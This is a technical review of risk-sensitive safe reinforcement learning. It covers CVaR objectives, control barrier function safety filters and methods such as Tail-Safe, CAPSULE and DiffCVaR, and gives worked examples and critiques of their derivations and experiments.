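*Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) combines a CVaR learner with a barrier filter to hedge derivatives. A bank that has sold options on a share index can lose heavily when the index moves sharply, so it trades other instruments to offset the loss. Tail-Safe trades instruments linked to the S&P 500 and to the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the next 30 days. CVaR is a natural objective because much of the danger comes from a few extreme days.

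The critic is an implicit quantile network. It takes a quantile level τ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and returns that quantile of the return. The policy learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. PPO relies on an advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action turned out than a baseline. Zhang uses an estimate of the CVaR of future losses, V_β, as the baseline:

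advantage = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

δₖ = loss at step k + γ · V_β(next state) − V_β(present state)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the sum relies on observed losses rather than on the critic.

This formula penalises risk less than it appears to. When λ = 1, all the V_β terms cancel except the first, and the advantage is the total observed loss minus V_β of the starting state. Subtracting a number that depends only on the state does not change the average direction of a policy update, so the learner minimises the mean loss. With a smaller λ, the learner does prefer next states with a low CVaR, but it still only averages over the randomness of the present step. For example, suppose on the last step one trade loses 5 for certain and another loses 100 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise. The mean losses are 5 and 4, while the averages over the worst 5% are 5 and 80. The formula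 favours the second trade for every λ. Zhang also mentions a CVaR objective for the whole episode, but the printed policy update omits it, and the table of recommended settings has no entry for λ. The policy's observations include prices, inventory and time to expiry, but neither the CVaR estimate nor the loss so far.

The update also has a sign problem. Zhang's algorithm minimises an expression that uses PPO's clipping, which discourages large policy changes, in the form meant for maximising rewards. Clipping therefore no longer restrains the changes it should, though a separate penalty on the distance from a slowly moving reference policy still does. Zhang derives an upper bound on worst-case CVaR from this penalty and presents the bound as protection against an inaccurate simulator. But limiting how far the policy moves does not limit how far the real market differs from the simulated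 one.

### Three formulas for the tail

Zhang uses the same symbol for the risk level in two conflicting ways. Zhang defines expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, as the average of losses at or above the quantile at the given level, so the worst 2.5% corresponds to a level of 0.975. The training schedule lowers the level from about 0.10 to 0.025, which makes sense only if the level is the tail fraction β.

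The formula for the learner's CVaR uses the wrong tail, because it integrates the quantiles of the loss from 0 to β, which are the smallest losses. The sample estimate beside it is correct because it negates the low quantiles of the return, which gives the largest losses. A proof in the appendix repeats the wrong integral, but the bound still holds because it depends only on the losses being bounded.

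Another weakness of the sample estimate is that it averages each quantile over the policy's possible actions before computing the tail. If the policy is equally likely to pick a trade that loses 0 or one that loses 100, the estimated tail loss is 50, but the worst 5% of outcomes all lose 100.

Another problem is in the tail-coverage controller, which is meant to keep enough samples in the tail when β is small. Zhang recommends between 64 and 512 quantile levels per update. With 64 uniform draws and β = 0.025, an average of 1.6 fall in the tail. Tail-Safe therefore draws τ from a density proportional to exp(−τ/T), where a lower temperature T favours low quantiles, and reweights the samples to compensate. A feedback controller adjusts T to bring the share of tail samples to a target such as 1.5β.

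The printed rule adds a positive multiple of the shortfall to the temperature T. At T = 2, about 3.2% of draws fall in the worst 2.5%, which is below the target of 3.75%, so the rule raises T. At T = 3 the share is only 2.9%, so the rule keeps raising T until T reaches its upper limit. Negative gains would correct this. Zhang's troubleshooting advice describes a higher temperature as less tilt, which confirms that raising T lowers the share. A second control, the tail boost, gives extra weight to tail samples and moves in the right direction. Since Zhang reports that coverage stayed close to its target in training, either the boost made up for the error or the code differs from the formula.

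Even a correct controller reduces only the noise from averaging the critic's output at randomly chosen quantile levels. By the rate in Zhang's theorem, taking 50% more tail samples reduces this noise by about 18%, but it adds no market crashes to the critic's training data.

### Tail-Safe's barrier program

The filter applies the discrete-time barrier condition to each business rule, with a slack ζ that is zero or positive:

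h(next state) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h(present state) − ζ

For a cap on leverage, h is the cap minus the current leverage. Similar functions cover short positions and drawdown, the fall in value from an earlier peak. Other constraints limit the size of a trade, its change from the previous trade, and the distance between the portfolio's exposure and its target. A sign gate requires every trade to agree with several signals about which direction is profitable.

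The program minimises the weighted squared distance from the nominal trade, plus a linear trading cost and a heavy penalty on slack. The trading cost can make it change a trade that breaks no rule. For example, with one instrument, unit weight and a cost of 1 per contract, it changes a proposal to buy 10 contracts into an order for 9, whereas the filter described earlier would have left the order at 10.

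The sign gate can make the program infeasible. Its threshold is a small positive number and a trade of zero scores zero, so not trading fails the gate. If two signals point in opposite directions, no trade passes. The slack doesn't fix this, because it relaxes only the barrier constraints. When the solver fails, the system applies a penalty, logs the event and can switch to a simpler controller. Zhang acknowledges that the guarantee no longer holds in such cases.

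Zhang also proves that the safe set remains invariant when the filter's model of the next state is slightly wrong. The proof assumes a bound on the model error and a safety margin large enough to cover it. The program as written has no such margin, so zero slack alone does not guarantee invariance under model error. The error bound also does not suit a drawdown limit, because drawdown depends on market prices, which the simulator generates from a diffusion with unbounded Gaussian steps.

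Near the expiry of an option, Tail-Safe tightens the exposure and trading-rate limits, partly to keep the program feasible. In any given state, tighter limits can only rule out trades, but they may help over time by keeping the portfolio away from difficult states. Zhang's proof that a feasible trade will exist at the next step requires only that some of the exposure limit be unused. But if the limit weighs errors in one direction twice as heavily as in another, the argument needs more than half of the limit to be unused.

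The agent also loses reward when the filter's slack is positive or the solver fails, but not when the filter corrects a trade without using slack. The penalty therefore trains the agent to avoid states in which the rules conflict, but not to propose trades that need no correction. The gap between proposed and executed actions can also affect learning stability.

A companion preprint, Zhang's *Tail-Safe Stochastic-Control SPX-VIX Hedging* (2025), moves CVaR into the objective of the barrier program. At each step, the program balances tail losses against trading costs, while the barrier constraints stay fixed. This would let a controller choose the less risky of two permitted actions without training a policy to do so. However, it needs a model of the loss distribution for each trade, and a one-step calculation can miss risks that build up over many steps. The preprint's abstract describes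 a different system, a portfolio-trading method called FR-LUX, which is a reason to treat both papers with care.

### What the hedging experiments show

Zhang tested Tail-Safe in a synthetic market. The simulator starts from option prices that permit no risk-free profit and derives share-price movements and a matching VIX from them. An artificial order book then executes the trades. The stress tests change the volatility surface, the correlation between shares and volatility, the effect of trades on prices, and the time to expiry. Zhang ran all methods on the same simulated paths.

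Tail-Safe improves the worst 1–3% of outcomes compared with a baseline that uses only the quadratic program, and the middle of the distribution stays about the same. Zhang shows this in plots and gives no measured values for VaR or expected shortfall in the text. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of CVaR, because the baseline has no learner at all.

The ablations, which remove one component at a time, are more informative in design. Zhang reports them only as directions of change relative to the full system:

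| Component removed | Tail losses | Mean or Sharpe ratio | Feasibility of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail-coverage controller | worse | lower | little change |
| Penalty on policy change | worse | mixed | little change |
| Sign gate and tightening near expiry | worse, especially near expiry | lower | lower |
| CVaR objective | worse | mixed | little change |

The last row directly tests putting risk in the objective. With a risk-neutral learner behind the same filter, the hard limits still held but the tail was worse, as the division of labour between learner and filter predicts. Without magnitudes, we can't tell whether the improvement from the risk-sensitive objective was larger than the variation between random seeds or worth the added complexity. The third row removes two safeguards together, so it does not show which one mattered.

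Zhang reports no violations of the hard limits whenever the program was feasible with zero slack, and calls infeasibility rare. The safety claim depends heavily on how rare it is. The main text refers to an appendix for the feasibility rates, but the appendix doesn't include them. The protocol mentions older runs with 200 and 400 paths, which would leave 5 and 10 paths in the tail at β = 0.025.

Tail-Safe is a single-author preprint from October 2025. Its experiments use only a synthetic market with simplified trade execution, and Zhang lists both among the limitations. The design is a clear example of the approach, but the experiments are weak evidence that the approach works.

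### Using risk to set the caution of each update

A learner can also use risk to decide how aggressively to update its policy. Feng's 2025 MIT doctoral thesis, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, takes this approach within the constrained decision process. Feng attributes the frequent violations in earlier methods to each update pursuing the highest possible task performance. This pushes the policy towards the edge of the constraint, where it is hardest to distinguish safe from unsafe using estimates from limited data.

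Suppose the permitted collision rate is 0.05, and the estimate for a new policy is 0.048 with a standard error of 0.01. The estimate is below the limit, but if the error is normally distributed, there is a 42% chance that the true rate is above it. An algorithm that uses only the estimate will accept the update and go on to improve performance. Feng's algorithm includes the risk of violation in the update, so it concentrates on the constraint when a violation is likely and on the task when a violation is unlikely.

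Feng reports up to 99% fewer constraint violations than leading baselines, with comparable task performance. The 99% figure comes from the most favourable comparison, so the typical reduction may be much smaller. The second part of the thesis adds a planner that breaks long tasks into short ones. Feng reports that this reduces risk by up to 74.2% in two-dimensional navigation and 49.3% in navigation from images.

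Feng's abstract describes no barrier filter. Without one, the designer doesn't have to write down h or a model of the dynamics, but nothing checks each action before the agent executes it. Tail-Safe's learner responds to the size of the worst losses, while Feng's responds to whether the policy as a whole will exceed its limit. In principle, a designer could add a barrier filter to Feng's method, since the method acts between updates and the filter acts at every step.

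### Guarding twice against the same hazard

The main objection to combining a risk-averse learner with a filter is that both may protect against the same danger, which reduces performance without adding protection. For example, a robot that has learned to avoid collisions may stay a metre from every wall, although the filter would have stopped it safely at ten centimetres.

The usual response is to train the agent with the filter on, as Zhang does. If the filter prevents every collision with a wall, those collisions disappear from the training data, and optimising CVaR makes the learner cautious about the remaining losses. This works less well when the filter's corrections reduce the agent's return, since the learner can then avoid losses by staying away from the boundary. Tail-Safe deliberately restores some of the overlap between the learner's caution and the filter's protection by penalising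 slack.

Some overlap between the learner and the filter may also be useful, because a policy that has learned to keep its distance from danger can still protect the agent when the filter's model is wrong. But the policy is a useful backup only if it fails for different reasons than the filter. In Tail-Safe, the learner trains in the same simulated market that the filter's model is meant to predict, so both may fail in an event that the simulator leaves out.

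Zhang's ablations don't show how much the CVaR objective and the filter's extra safeguards overlap, because they remove each one separately but never both. If removing both did much more harm than the two separate losses added together, each must have been compensating for the other's absence, and at least part of the caution was redundant.

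## Putting risk inside the barrier constraint

A learner that minimises tail losses can make dangerous situations rarer, but it cannot correct the filter's errors in those situations when a person moves unexpectedly or the robot model is slightly wrong. One solution is to include the uncertainty in the barrier constraint, so that the filter requires a tolerable outcome even in the bad cases. The constraint then applies to any action the learner proposes, from the start of training.

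The engineer must describe the uncertainty to the filter, and the methods below differ mainly in whether they require a known noise distribution, a set of samples, a distribution over possible dynamics, or a large batch of recorded data.

### The Gaussian case

Take the robot 2 m from an obstacle, and suppose the obstacle now moves a little at random. The distance changes at the rate dh/dt = u + w, where w is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.5 m/s. The barrier condition asks for H ≥ 0, where

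H = dh/dt + αh = u + w + αh

H is now a random variable with mean μ = u + αh and standard deviation σ. Large values of H are good, so CVaR is the average of H over its lower tail, the worst fraction β of cases.

For a standard Gaussian variable Z, write φ for its density and Φ for its cumulative distribution. The worst fraction β lies below z = Φ⁻¹(β). The average of Z there is 1/β times the integral of tφ(t) up to z, and this integral equals −φ(z), because the derivative of φ(t) is −tφ(t). Shifting by μ and scaling by σ gives

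CVaR(H) = μ − κ(β)σ, with κ(β) = φ(Φ⁻¹(β)) / β

The filter therefore requires μ − κ(β)σ ≥ 0. For the robot, this means u ≥ −αh + κ(β)σ. With α = 1 per second, the limits at 2 m are as follows.

| β | κ(β) | Speed limit at 2 m | Probability that H < 0 at the limit | Distance at which the limit is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean only) | 0 | 2.00 m/s | 50% | 0 m |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.60 m/s | 21% | 0.40 m |
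| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.12 m/s | 4% | 0.88 m |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.67 m/s | 0.4% | 1.33 m |

The mean is a poor basis for safety because a robot at the limit in the first row breaks the barrier condition half the time.

The constraint also implies a chance constraint, with the probability of a violation at most β. At β = 0.1, the worst 10% of cases must average at least zero, so the best of them is at least zero, and so are the other 90%. For Gaussian noise, Wang and colleagues derive the exact probability, Φ(−κ(β)), which is about 4% at β = 0.1. A violation here means that the robot approaches faster than the barrier permits, which at 2 m is far from a collision.

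The new constraint is still linear in the action u. In the general formula of Wang and colleagues, μ contains the term ∇h·g(x)u, while σ depends only on the positions of the robot and obstacle and the spread of the obstacle's motion. The filter therefore remains a quadratic program, with one more number to compute per obstacle. They extend this to mixtures of Gaussians by imposing one such constraint per component. If the noise grew with the action, as when wheels slip more at high speed, σ would depend on u and the problem would no longer be a quadratic program.

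With constant σ, the inequality is the same as u ≥ −α(h − κσ/α), which is the ordinary barrier condition with a safety margin of κσ/α. At β = 0.1 the margin is 0.88 m. Lowering α to 0.5 per second doubles the margin to 1.75 m and cuts the speed limit at 2 m to 0.12 m/s. Setting both α and β cautiously therefore restricts speed more than either setting suggests.

For a single Gaussian, a CVaR constraint at β = 0.1 is identical to a chance constraint at 4%, so the simpler chance constraint would work equally well with a stricter limit. The two constraints can differ for other distributions. Suppose a person stands still 96% of the time and lunges at the robot 4% of the time. A chance constraint at 5% lets the robot move at 2 m/s however fast the lunge is, because the lunge's probability is below the limit. CVaR at β = 0.05 permits 1.2 m/s if the lunge is at 1 m/s, and 0.4 m/s if it is at 2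 m/s.

### Where CVaR barriers came from

Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020), in *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, introduced the idea for systems that move in discrete steps. They objected to safety on average because it is meaningful only over a large number of runs, and a robot may not survive the first few. In the notation used here, their condition is

CVaR(h(next state)) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h(present state)

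For the noisy obstacle this gives the same speed limits as above, provided that w holds its value throughout each step.

The main theorem extends the condition over time by induction. CVaR is monotone, so applying it to both sides of the second step's inequality preserves the inequality. CVaR is also positively homogeneous, so the factor (1 − αΔt) can move outside it. After two steps, the CVaR of the CVaR of h is therefore at least (1 − αΔt)² times the starting value, and the same argument extends the bound to any number of steps. The proof directly uses these two of the four coherence properties. The theorem guarantees that the nested CVaR stays non-negative, which is weaker than forward invariance because individual runs can still leave the safe set.

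The theory assumes that the disturbance takes one of finitely many values, with known probabilities that do not change with time, the state or the action. For several obstacles, Ahmadi and colleagues apply CVaR to the smallest of the barrier values, which is stricter than constraining each one separately. With two people as obstacles and β = 0.1, separate constraints could allow a combined violation probability of up to 20%, while the joint constraint limits it to 10%.

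To compute CVaR inside the filter, Ahmadi and colleagues print the formula for costs, which is the minimum over ξ from the delivery example. But larger values of h are safer, so this formula averages the safest outcomes. Their program then treats ξ as a free variable, so a solver can satisfy the constraint for any action by making ξ large. The correct formula is the maximum over ξ of ξ − E[max(ξ − h, 0)]/β. For the linear systems and linear barriers they consider, this gives an ordinary quadratic program, whereas the printed formula requires a harder method that finds only local solutions. The error doesn't affect the theorem, which uses the definition of CVaR as a tail average.

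The method was applied to a simulated two-legged robot. A linear model approximated the robot's walk from one footstep to the next, and the model's error was treated as the disturbance. In the illustrated run, the robot entered the unsafe region both without a barrier and with a barrier on the mean, but stayed out of it with the CVaR barrier.

### When the noise distribution is in doubt

The Gaussian limits are reliable only if the distribution is close to Gaussian. If an engineer trusts the mean and standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution, Cantelli's inequality, which Mitta and colleagues used for their risk bound, gives a worst-case requirement of μ ≥ 3σ at β = 0.1. The robot's speed limit at 2 m would then fall from 1.12 to 0.5 m/s.

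A more flexible approach starts from recorded samples and allows for every distribution within a certain distance of them. The usual distance is the Wasserstein metric, the average distance probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control Barrier Function using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Chriat and Sun (2023) built a barrier on the worst CVaR among these distributions. Their method needs samples of the noise, and the user has to choose the maximum distance, ρ.

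A small β magnifies the effect of the radius ρ. The worst-case distribution within that radius moves probability only in the tail, so for noise that enters linearly, its CVaR is lower than the original by ρ/β. In the noisy example, ρ = 0.05 m/s lowers the limit by a further 0.5 m/s at β = 0.1, to 0.62 m/s. At β = 0.01 the reduction is 5 m/s, and the robot would have to retreat at 4.3 m/s from an obstacle 2 m away. Few robots can do that, so the constraint would be infeasible.

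A filter can compute the CVaR of the barrier condition, as in the Gaussian case above, or compute the CVaR of h first and impose the barrier condition on the result. Chriat and Sun choose the second order, which keeps the CVaR of h itself within the safe range. This requires the derivative of CVaR with respect to the state. Since CVaR is the solution of an optimisation problem, they obtain the derivative by differentiating that problem's optimality conditions.

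Chriat and Sun apply the barrier condition to the CVaR of h. They describe the other order, which takes the CVaR of the barrier condition itself, as a relaxed criterion. For a fixed noise distribution and the linear rate αh, however, that order is at least as strict as theirs. The CVaR of h changes at the average of dh/dt over the cases where h is worst. The barrier condition averaged over those cases cannot be lower than its average over its own worst cases, so any action that passes the other test also passes theirs. Their order may therefore be less conservative, which is the reason to use it. Chriat and Sun compared their barrier with ordinary ones in simulations of first-order and second-order systems, and report that theirs stayed safe under shifted noise.

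The companion paper *Distributionally Safe Reinforcement Learning under Model Uncertainty* (Chriat and Sun, 2023) brings the Wasserstein ball into reinforcement learning. The agent learns with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, and a safety filter corrects its proposed actions. The disturbance acts on the robot's dynamics, and the barrier condition must hold for the worst distribution in the ball, but only on average. For the noisy obstacle, a radius of ρ = 0.05 m/s lowers the speed limit from 2 to 1.95 m/s, and at that speed the robot would still break the barrier condition 46% of the time. The radius protects against error in the estimated mean but not against the spread of the disturbance. Chriat and Sun note that a chance constraint would also fit their framework.

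To reduce the computation needed for training, Chriat and Sun avoid searching for the worst distribution inside the filter. A quadratic program corrects the action for a given disturbance, and a gradient step then changes the disturbance to reduce the agent's return. They reason that a disturbance that makes safety harder to maintain will also reduce the return. This is often true, but a disturbance that pushes the robot away from both its goal and the obstacle reduces the return without creating danger. They report that their method is much safer than policies trained without regard to uncertainty, but this is a weak comparison because their method also adds a filter.

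### Learning the barrier as a value function

All these methods assume that someone has written down h. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, learn it instead. They define a cost c that is never negative and is at least some positive constant in every unsafe state. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a backup policy whose only goal is to minimise the expected discounted sum of this cost, V(x). If every state with V(x) ≤ v_max lies in the safe set, then

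h(x) = v_max − V(x)

can serve as the barrier. They train the task policy separately.

The risk measure is the entropic one, applied to V, and they write β for its parameter θ. Its average runs over the process noise and over a distribution of possible dynamics, so the filter takes account of ignorance of the model as well as randomness in the world. It requires the entropic measure of V(next state) to be at most a threshold v, which is below v_max. The probability that the next state has V above v_max is then at most

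δ = exp(−θ(v_max − v))

The exponential exp(θ(V − v_max)) is at least 1 whenever V exceeds v_max and is positive everywhere else, so its expectation is at least the probability that V exceeds v_max. With θ = 10 and a gap of 0.3 between the thresholds, δ is about 5%. Raising θ and widening the gap would lower δ, but even the backup policy might then violate the constraint.

If the engineer fixes δ and always picks the θ that makes the constraint easiest to meet, the constraint limits the entropic value at risk at level δ, a measure from the delivery example. Applied to H in the noisy example at δ = 0.1, this measure permits 0.93 m/s, compared with 1.12 m/s for CVaR. The actual violation probability at 0.93 m/s is 1.6%. The bound is cautious because it must also hold for other distributions.

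The method needs a known noise distribution and a known distribution over the dynamics, for example from Bayesian regression or an ensemble of networks. Lederer and colleagues prove that the backup policy will satisfy the risk condition for some θ and v if staying safe is not too hard. Roughly, some policy must do better than staying at its present cost forever, and the cost of unsafe states must be large enough. Inside the certified set, the filter is then always feasible because it can use the backup policy's action, which is an advantage over the hand-written constraints earlier in this section. But the theorem guarantees only that δ is below 1, so it could be 0.01 or 0.9 depending on the noise and the dynamics.

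They also derive a test for the opposite conclusion. A negative θ makes the entropic measure risk-seeking. If even this optimistic value of V(next state) exceeds v_max in a single state, the set cannot have a low violation probability. For some policies, neither test is conclusive.

With unbounded noise, the guarantee covers one step at a time. For disturbances with a known maximum size, Lederer and colleagues obtain a guarantee for all future steps. The unknown dynamics are drawn once and stay fixed, so checking a grid of states in advance accounts for the model's uncertainty once rather than at each step. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. They recommend this version for small disturbances and mild nonlinearities.

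A simple experiment compared the risk measure with a uniform margin by having a vehicle pass a circular obstacle, with uncertainty affecting only its vertical motion. Tightening the threshold kept the vehicle away from the obstacle on every side. Using θ = 10 instead kept it away above and below the obstacle but let it pass close at the sides.

The second experiment used Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with a speed limit and a randomly perturbed body mass. Raising θ reduced both violations and reward, so θ can be used to adjust the trade-off between them. A filter that planned ten steps ahead had about as many violations as the cautious settings but received less reward. Each setting ran for 100 steps with five random seeds. The theorem does not apply to these runs because the filter enforced its constraint through a fixed penalty to let the robot recover after a violation. The runs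 also do not establish how close the real violation rate comes to δ.

A follow-up by Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, extends the method to several agents that know each other's states but not each other's actions. Each agent either assumes the others will take the worst-case actions or stays close to a joint policy known to be safe. When the first rule is infeasible, the agents switch to the second.

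### CAPSULE and margins from a learned model

When no model exists, an agent can learn one from recorded data and widen the margin where its predictions are uncertain. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains an ensemble of neural networks on a million recorded transitions before the agent starts to learn its task. Each network predicts the change in the state as f(s) + g(s)a, which is linear in the action a, along with a standard deviation σ(s). Earlier work found that requiring this linear form can make learning unstable when the model is learned during the agent's training. With offline training, the linear ensemble predicted about as well as an unrestricted one.

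The filter averages the networks and applies the discrete barrier condition to a pessimistic prediction:

h(s + f(s) + g(s)a − pσ(s)) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h(s) − ζ

Here p sets the width of the confidence interval and ζ is a heavily penalized slack variable. The executed action is the sum of the policy's proposal, the filter's correction and the output of a third network, which learns to reproduce past corrections so that the filter has less to correct.

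Narava and colleagues tested CAPSULE on three simulated robots that earn reward for moving fast and incur a cost when they exceed a speed limit. They trained for a million steps with five random seeds. CAPSULE had the fewest violations on all three robots, and its returns were generally comparable to those of the baselines. On two, one baseline earned a higher return by breaking the limit far more often.

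The baselines were three methods for constrained decision processes, with the permitted cost set to zero. None uses a barrier, so the comparison cannot show whether the uncertainty margin helped or any reasonable filter would have done as well. A run with p = 0 would have shown which. CAPSULE also had the million recorded transitions, as many as its online steps, and the violation counts exclude any violations that occurred while those transitions were collected.

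One weakness of the margin is that σ leaves out the disagreement between the networks, which is the sign of missing data. Narava and colleagues describe σ as part of an estimate of total uncertainty, but they compute it by averaging the noise levels that the individual networks predict. If three networks predict speeds of 1, 2 and 3 m/s, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the filter uses 2 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. Including the disagreement would raise the standard deviation to about 0.82 m/s.

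The other weakness is the minus sign in front of pσ. Subtracting pσ from the predicted state is cautious only if h increases with the state, as it does when the state is distance from a wall. For a speed limit, the natural barrier is the limit minus the speed, so lowering the predicted speed makes the robot look safer. With a limit of 2 m/s, a predicted speed of 2.1 m/s and pσ = 0.2, the formula uses 1.9 m/s and allows the action. Unless the code uses a different sign or a different h, the margin loosened the constraint in the tasks that Narava and colleagues tested.

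The paper refers to provable safety constraints but states no theorem, and any proof would have to assume that the recorded data cover the states the agent will visit. The experiments are reasonable evidence that a model learned offline can support a barrier filter on fairly complex robots, but not that the uncertainty term helps.

### Whether one risk level can suit every situation

A filter with a fixed β applies the same risk level in an empty hall and in a crowd. Suppose the robot stands between two people who each move with σ = 0.5 m/s, and α = 1 per second. Both constraints can hold only if the distance to each person is at least κσ/α. With 1 m free on either side, the robot can move at up to 0.12 m/s in either direction if β = 0.1, but if β = 0.01 it has no permitted action, not even standing still. In a hall where the nearest person is 5 m away, β = 0.01 permits speeds up to 3.7 m/s,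 so it doesn't restrict a slower robot.

Wang and colleagues make this objection to earlier CVaR filters. In their simulated crowd of 20 moving obstacles, a CVaR filter with a fixed risk level and no learned policy reached the goal in 54.6% of 500 episodes, compared with 57.0% for a plain barrier filter that ignored the uncertainty. The gap is within sampling error, so putting risk in the constraint brought no measurable benefit, even though the simulator gave the CVaR filter the true noise parameters. Every failure of both filters was a collision. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to infeasibility, since no evasive action satisfies the constraints once the robot is surrounded.

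The plain filter failed about as often, so these numbers do not show that the fixed risk level caused the failures. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy through the CVaR filter, with the risk level and a small extra margin both fixed, it succeeded in 84.8% of episodes, compared with 80.4% for the same kind of policy without a filter. Good proposed actions, which keep the robot out of places where it can be trapped, mattered far more here than the filter did.

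The margin can also adapt while β stays fixed, because it is proportional to σ. At β = 0.1, it shrinks from 0.88 m to 0.18 m if the person is sitting down and σ is only 0.1 m/s. Better estimates of the uncertainty can therefore provide much of the adaptation that critics want without changing β. Lederer and colleagues offer a compromise, a filter that can hold a target violation probability fixed while choosing a new θ and threshold at each step. It uses a different probability only when the target cannot be met.

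Neither remedy helps the robot with 1 m of clearance on either side and a β of 0.01. Unless it accepts a higher risk, it has no permitted action, so the method needs a way to decide when a higher risk is justified. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) makes the risk level adjustable for this reason, and Wang and colleagues let the policy learn it.

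## Letting the agent choose the barrier's risk level

Whether a robot should accept more risk depends on what else it could do. If two people are approaching it from both sides, moving quickly past one of them may be safest, because waiting leaves it exposed to both, but if they are about to walk away, it is better to stand still. Writing a rule for every case is hard, but a policy can learn from many simulated trips which kinds of caution work and set the filter's risk level accordingly.

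Hand-written rules for adjusting the risk level have not done well so far. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* uses such a rule. When Wang and colleagues ran that method in their simulated crowd, it reached the goal in 52.0% of episodes, no better than the filter with a fixed risk level. Their own method, DiffCVaR, replaces the rule with a learned policy.

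### How DiffCVaR works

DiffCVaR repeats four steps every 0.1 seconds:

1. A neural network reads the last three observations of the robot, its goal and the obstacles around it. It treats them as a graph and learns which obstacles deserve the most weight.
2. The policy outputs a nominal speed and turning rate. For each obstacle, it also outputs a risk level β and a safety margin, which the filter adds to the obstacle's radius.
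3. The filter takes the three nearest obstacles and considers three ways in which each might move: straight on, with probability 0.6, or with a sudden swerve to the left or right, with probability 0.2 each. Every one of these modes has its own Gaussian noise, so the filter has nine constraints of the form μ − κ(β)σ ≥ 0.
4. The quadratic program with these nine constraints returns the executed action. If no action meets them all, slack variables relax them.

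Wang and colleagues train the policy with the filter in place and pass gradients through the quadratic program, so each update accounts for how the risk levels and margins changed the executed action.

The policy can divide risk among the three obstacles but cannot change the total, because their risk levels must add up to 0.5. Nor can it use the margins to loosen the constraints, since a margin can only make an obstacle larger. In the earlier example, the robot has 1 m of free space on either side, with α = 1 per second and σ = 0.5 m/s. If both people get β = 0.25, it can move at up to 0.36 m/s in either direction. If the person on the right gets 0.45 and the person on the left gets 0.05, it must move right at between 0.03 and 0.56 m/s.

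A separate constraint for each mode does not depend on how likely that mode is. Suppose a person 2 m away usually stands still and occasionally lunges at 1 m/s. The constraint for the lunge limits the robot to 1 m/s whether lunges have a probability of 20% or 0.1%. At 0.1%, a constraint on the CVaR of the whole mixture at β = 0.05 would permit 1.98 m/s.

Satisfying the CVaR constraint for each mode separately does not always satisfy it for the whole mixture, although Wang and colleagues say it does. Suppose H, the sum dh/dt + αh, is 0 half the time and otherwise Gaussian with mean 1.755 and standard deviation 1. At β = 0.1, each mode has a CVaR of zero, but the worst 10% of the mixture averages about −0.08. This mistake does not affect their safety proof, which relies only on the chance constraint, because the separate constraints do guarantee the chance constraint.

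### The crowd test

The test takes place in a simulated 12 m by 12 m square with 20 moving obstacles that do not avoid the robot. Wang and colleagues ran ten random seeds of 50 episodes each. They also tested the trained policy with 30 obstacles, and with obstacles of radius 0.5 m instead of 0.4 m.

One baseline comes from *BarrierNet* (2021), which made a barrier filter the last layer of a neural network so that the network could learn the filter's parameters. It assumes that obstacles move predictably. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal.

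| Method | 20 obstacles | 30 obstacles | Larger obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffCVaR | 97.0% | 88.2% | 95.2% |
| BarrierNet | 83.2% | – | – |
| Plain reinforcement learning, filter added after training | 65.0% | 48.2% | 58.2% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 58.2% | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| CVaR filter with fixed risk, no learned policy | 54.6% | 40.4% | 47.2% |

DiffCVaR's lead is far too large to be sampling error, and it holds up in crowds denser than those used in training. But much of its lead over plain reinforcement learning comes from its graph network, which gives it a better view of the crowd and which the plain policy lacks, rather than from its treatment of risk. A policy with that network and no filter succeeds 80.4% of the time, so the network accounts for about 22 of the 39 points between plain reinforcement learning and DiffCVaR.

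The graph network also complicates the comparison between training with the filter and adding it afterwards. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between 65.0% and 97.0% largely to joint training, but the 65.0% comes from the weaker policy. A fair test would add the filter to the trained graph-network policy, but they do not report one.

Like the fixed-risk CVaR filter, DiffCVaR got the true parameters of the obstacles' motion from the simulator. Wang and colleagues did this to isolate the filter's effect, and they suggest that a learned motion predictor could supply the parameters instead. If that predictor underestimated how often people swerve, every β would correspond to a different actual risk than it did when the policy was trained.

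### What the learned risk level contributes

To find out which outputs matter, Wang and colleagues trained versions of DiffCVaR with the risk levels fixed, the margin fixed at 5 cm, or both.

| | Margin fixed | Margin learned |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels fixed | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Risk levels learned | 85.4% | 97.0% |

Learning the margin alone adds 7.2 points. Learning the risk levels alone adds 0.6 points, well within sampling error, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points over 500 episodes. Once the policy also learns the margin, learning the risk levels adds another 5.0 points, about 3.5 standard errors. In the table, then, learned risk levels helped only in combination with a learned margin, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' conclusion that each factor contributes independently.

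The constraint itself suggests why the margin matters more. If d is the distance between the centres of robot and obstacle, and R is the sum of their radii, the robot may close in on the obstacle at no more than

α(d² − (R + margin)²) / (2d) − κ(β)σ

The standard deviation σ of a swerve in the test is 0.2 m/s. With d = 2 m, R = 0.8 m and α = 1 per second, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.01 therefore cuts the permitted speed by 0.37 m/s. Raising the margin from zero to about 1.5R (1.2 m), which DiffCVaR allows, cuts it by 0.84 m/s. If σ were 0.5 m/s, the same change in β would cut the speed by 0.93 m/s, so the learned risk level might affect speed more in a crowd that moves less predictably.

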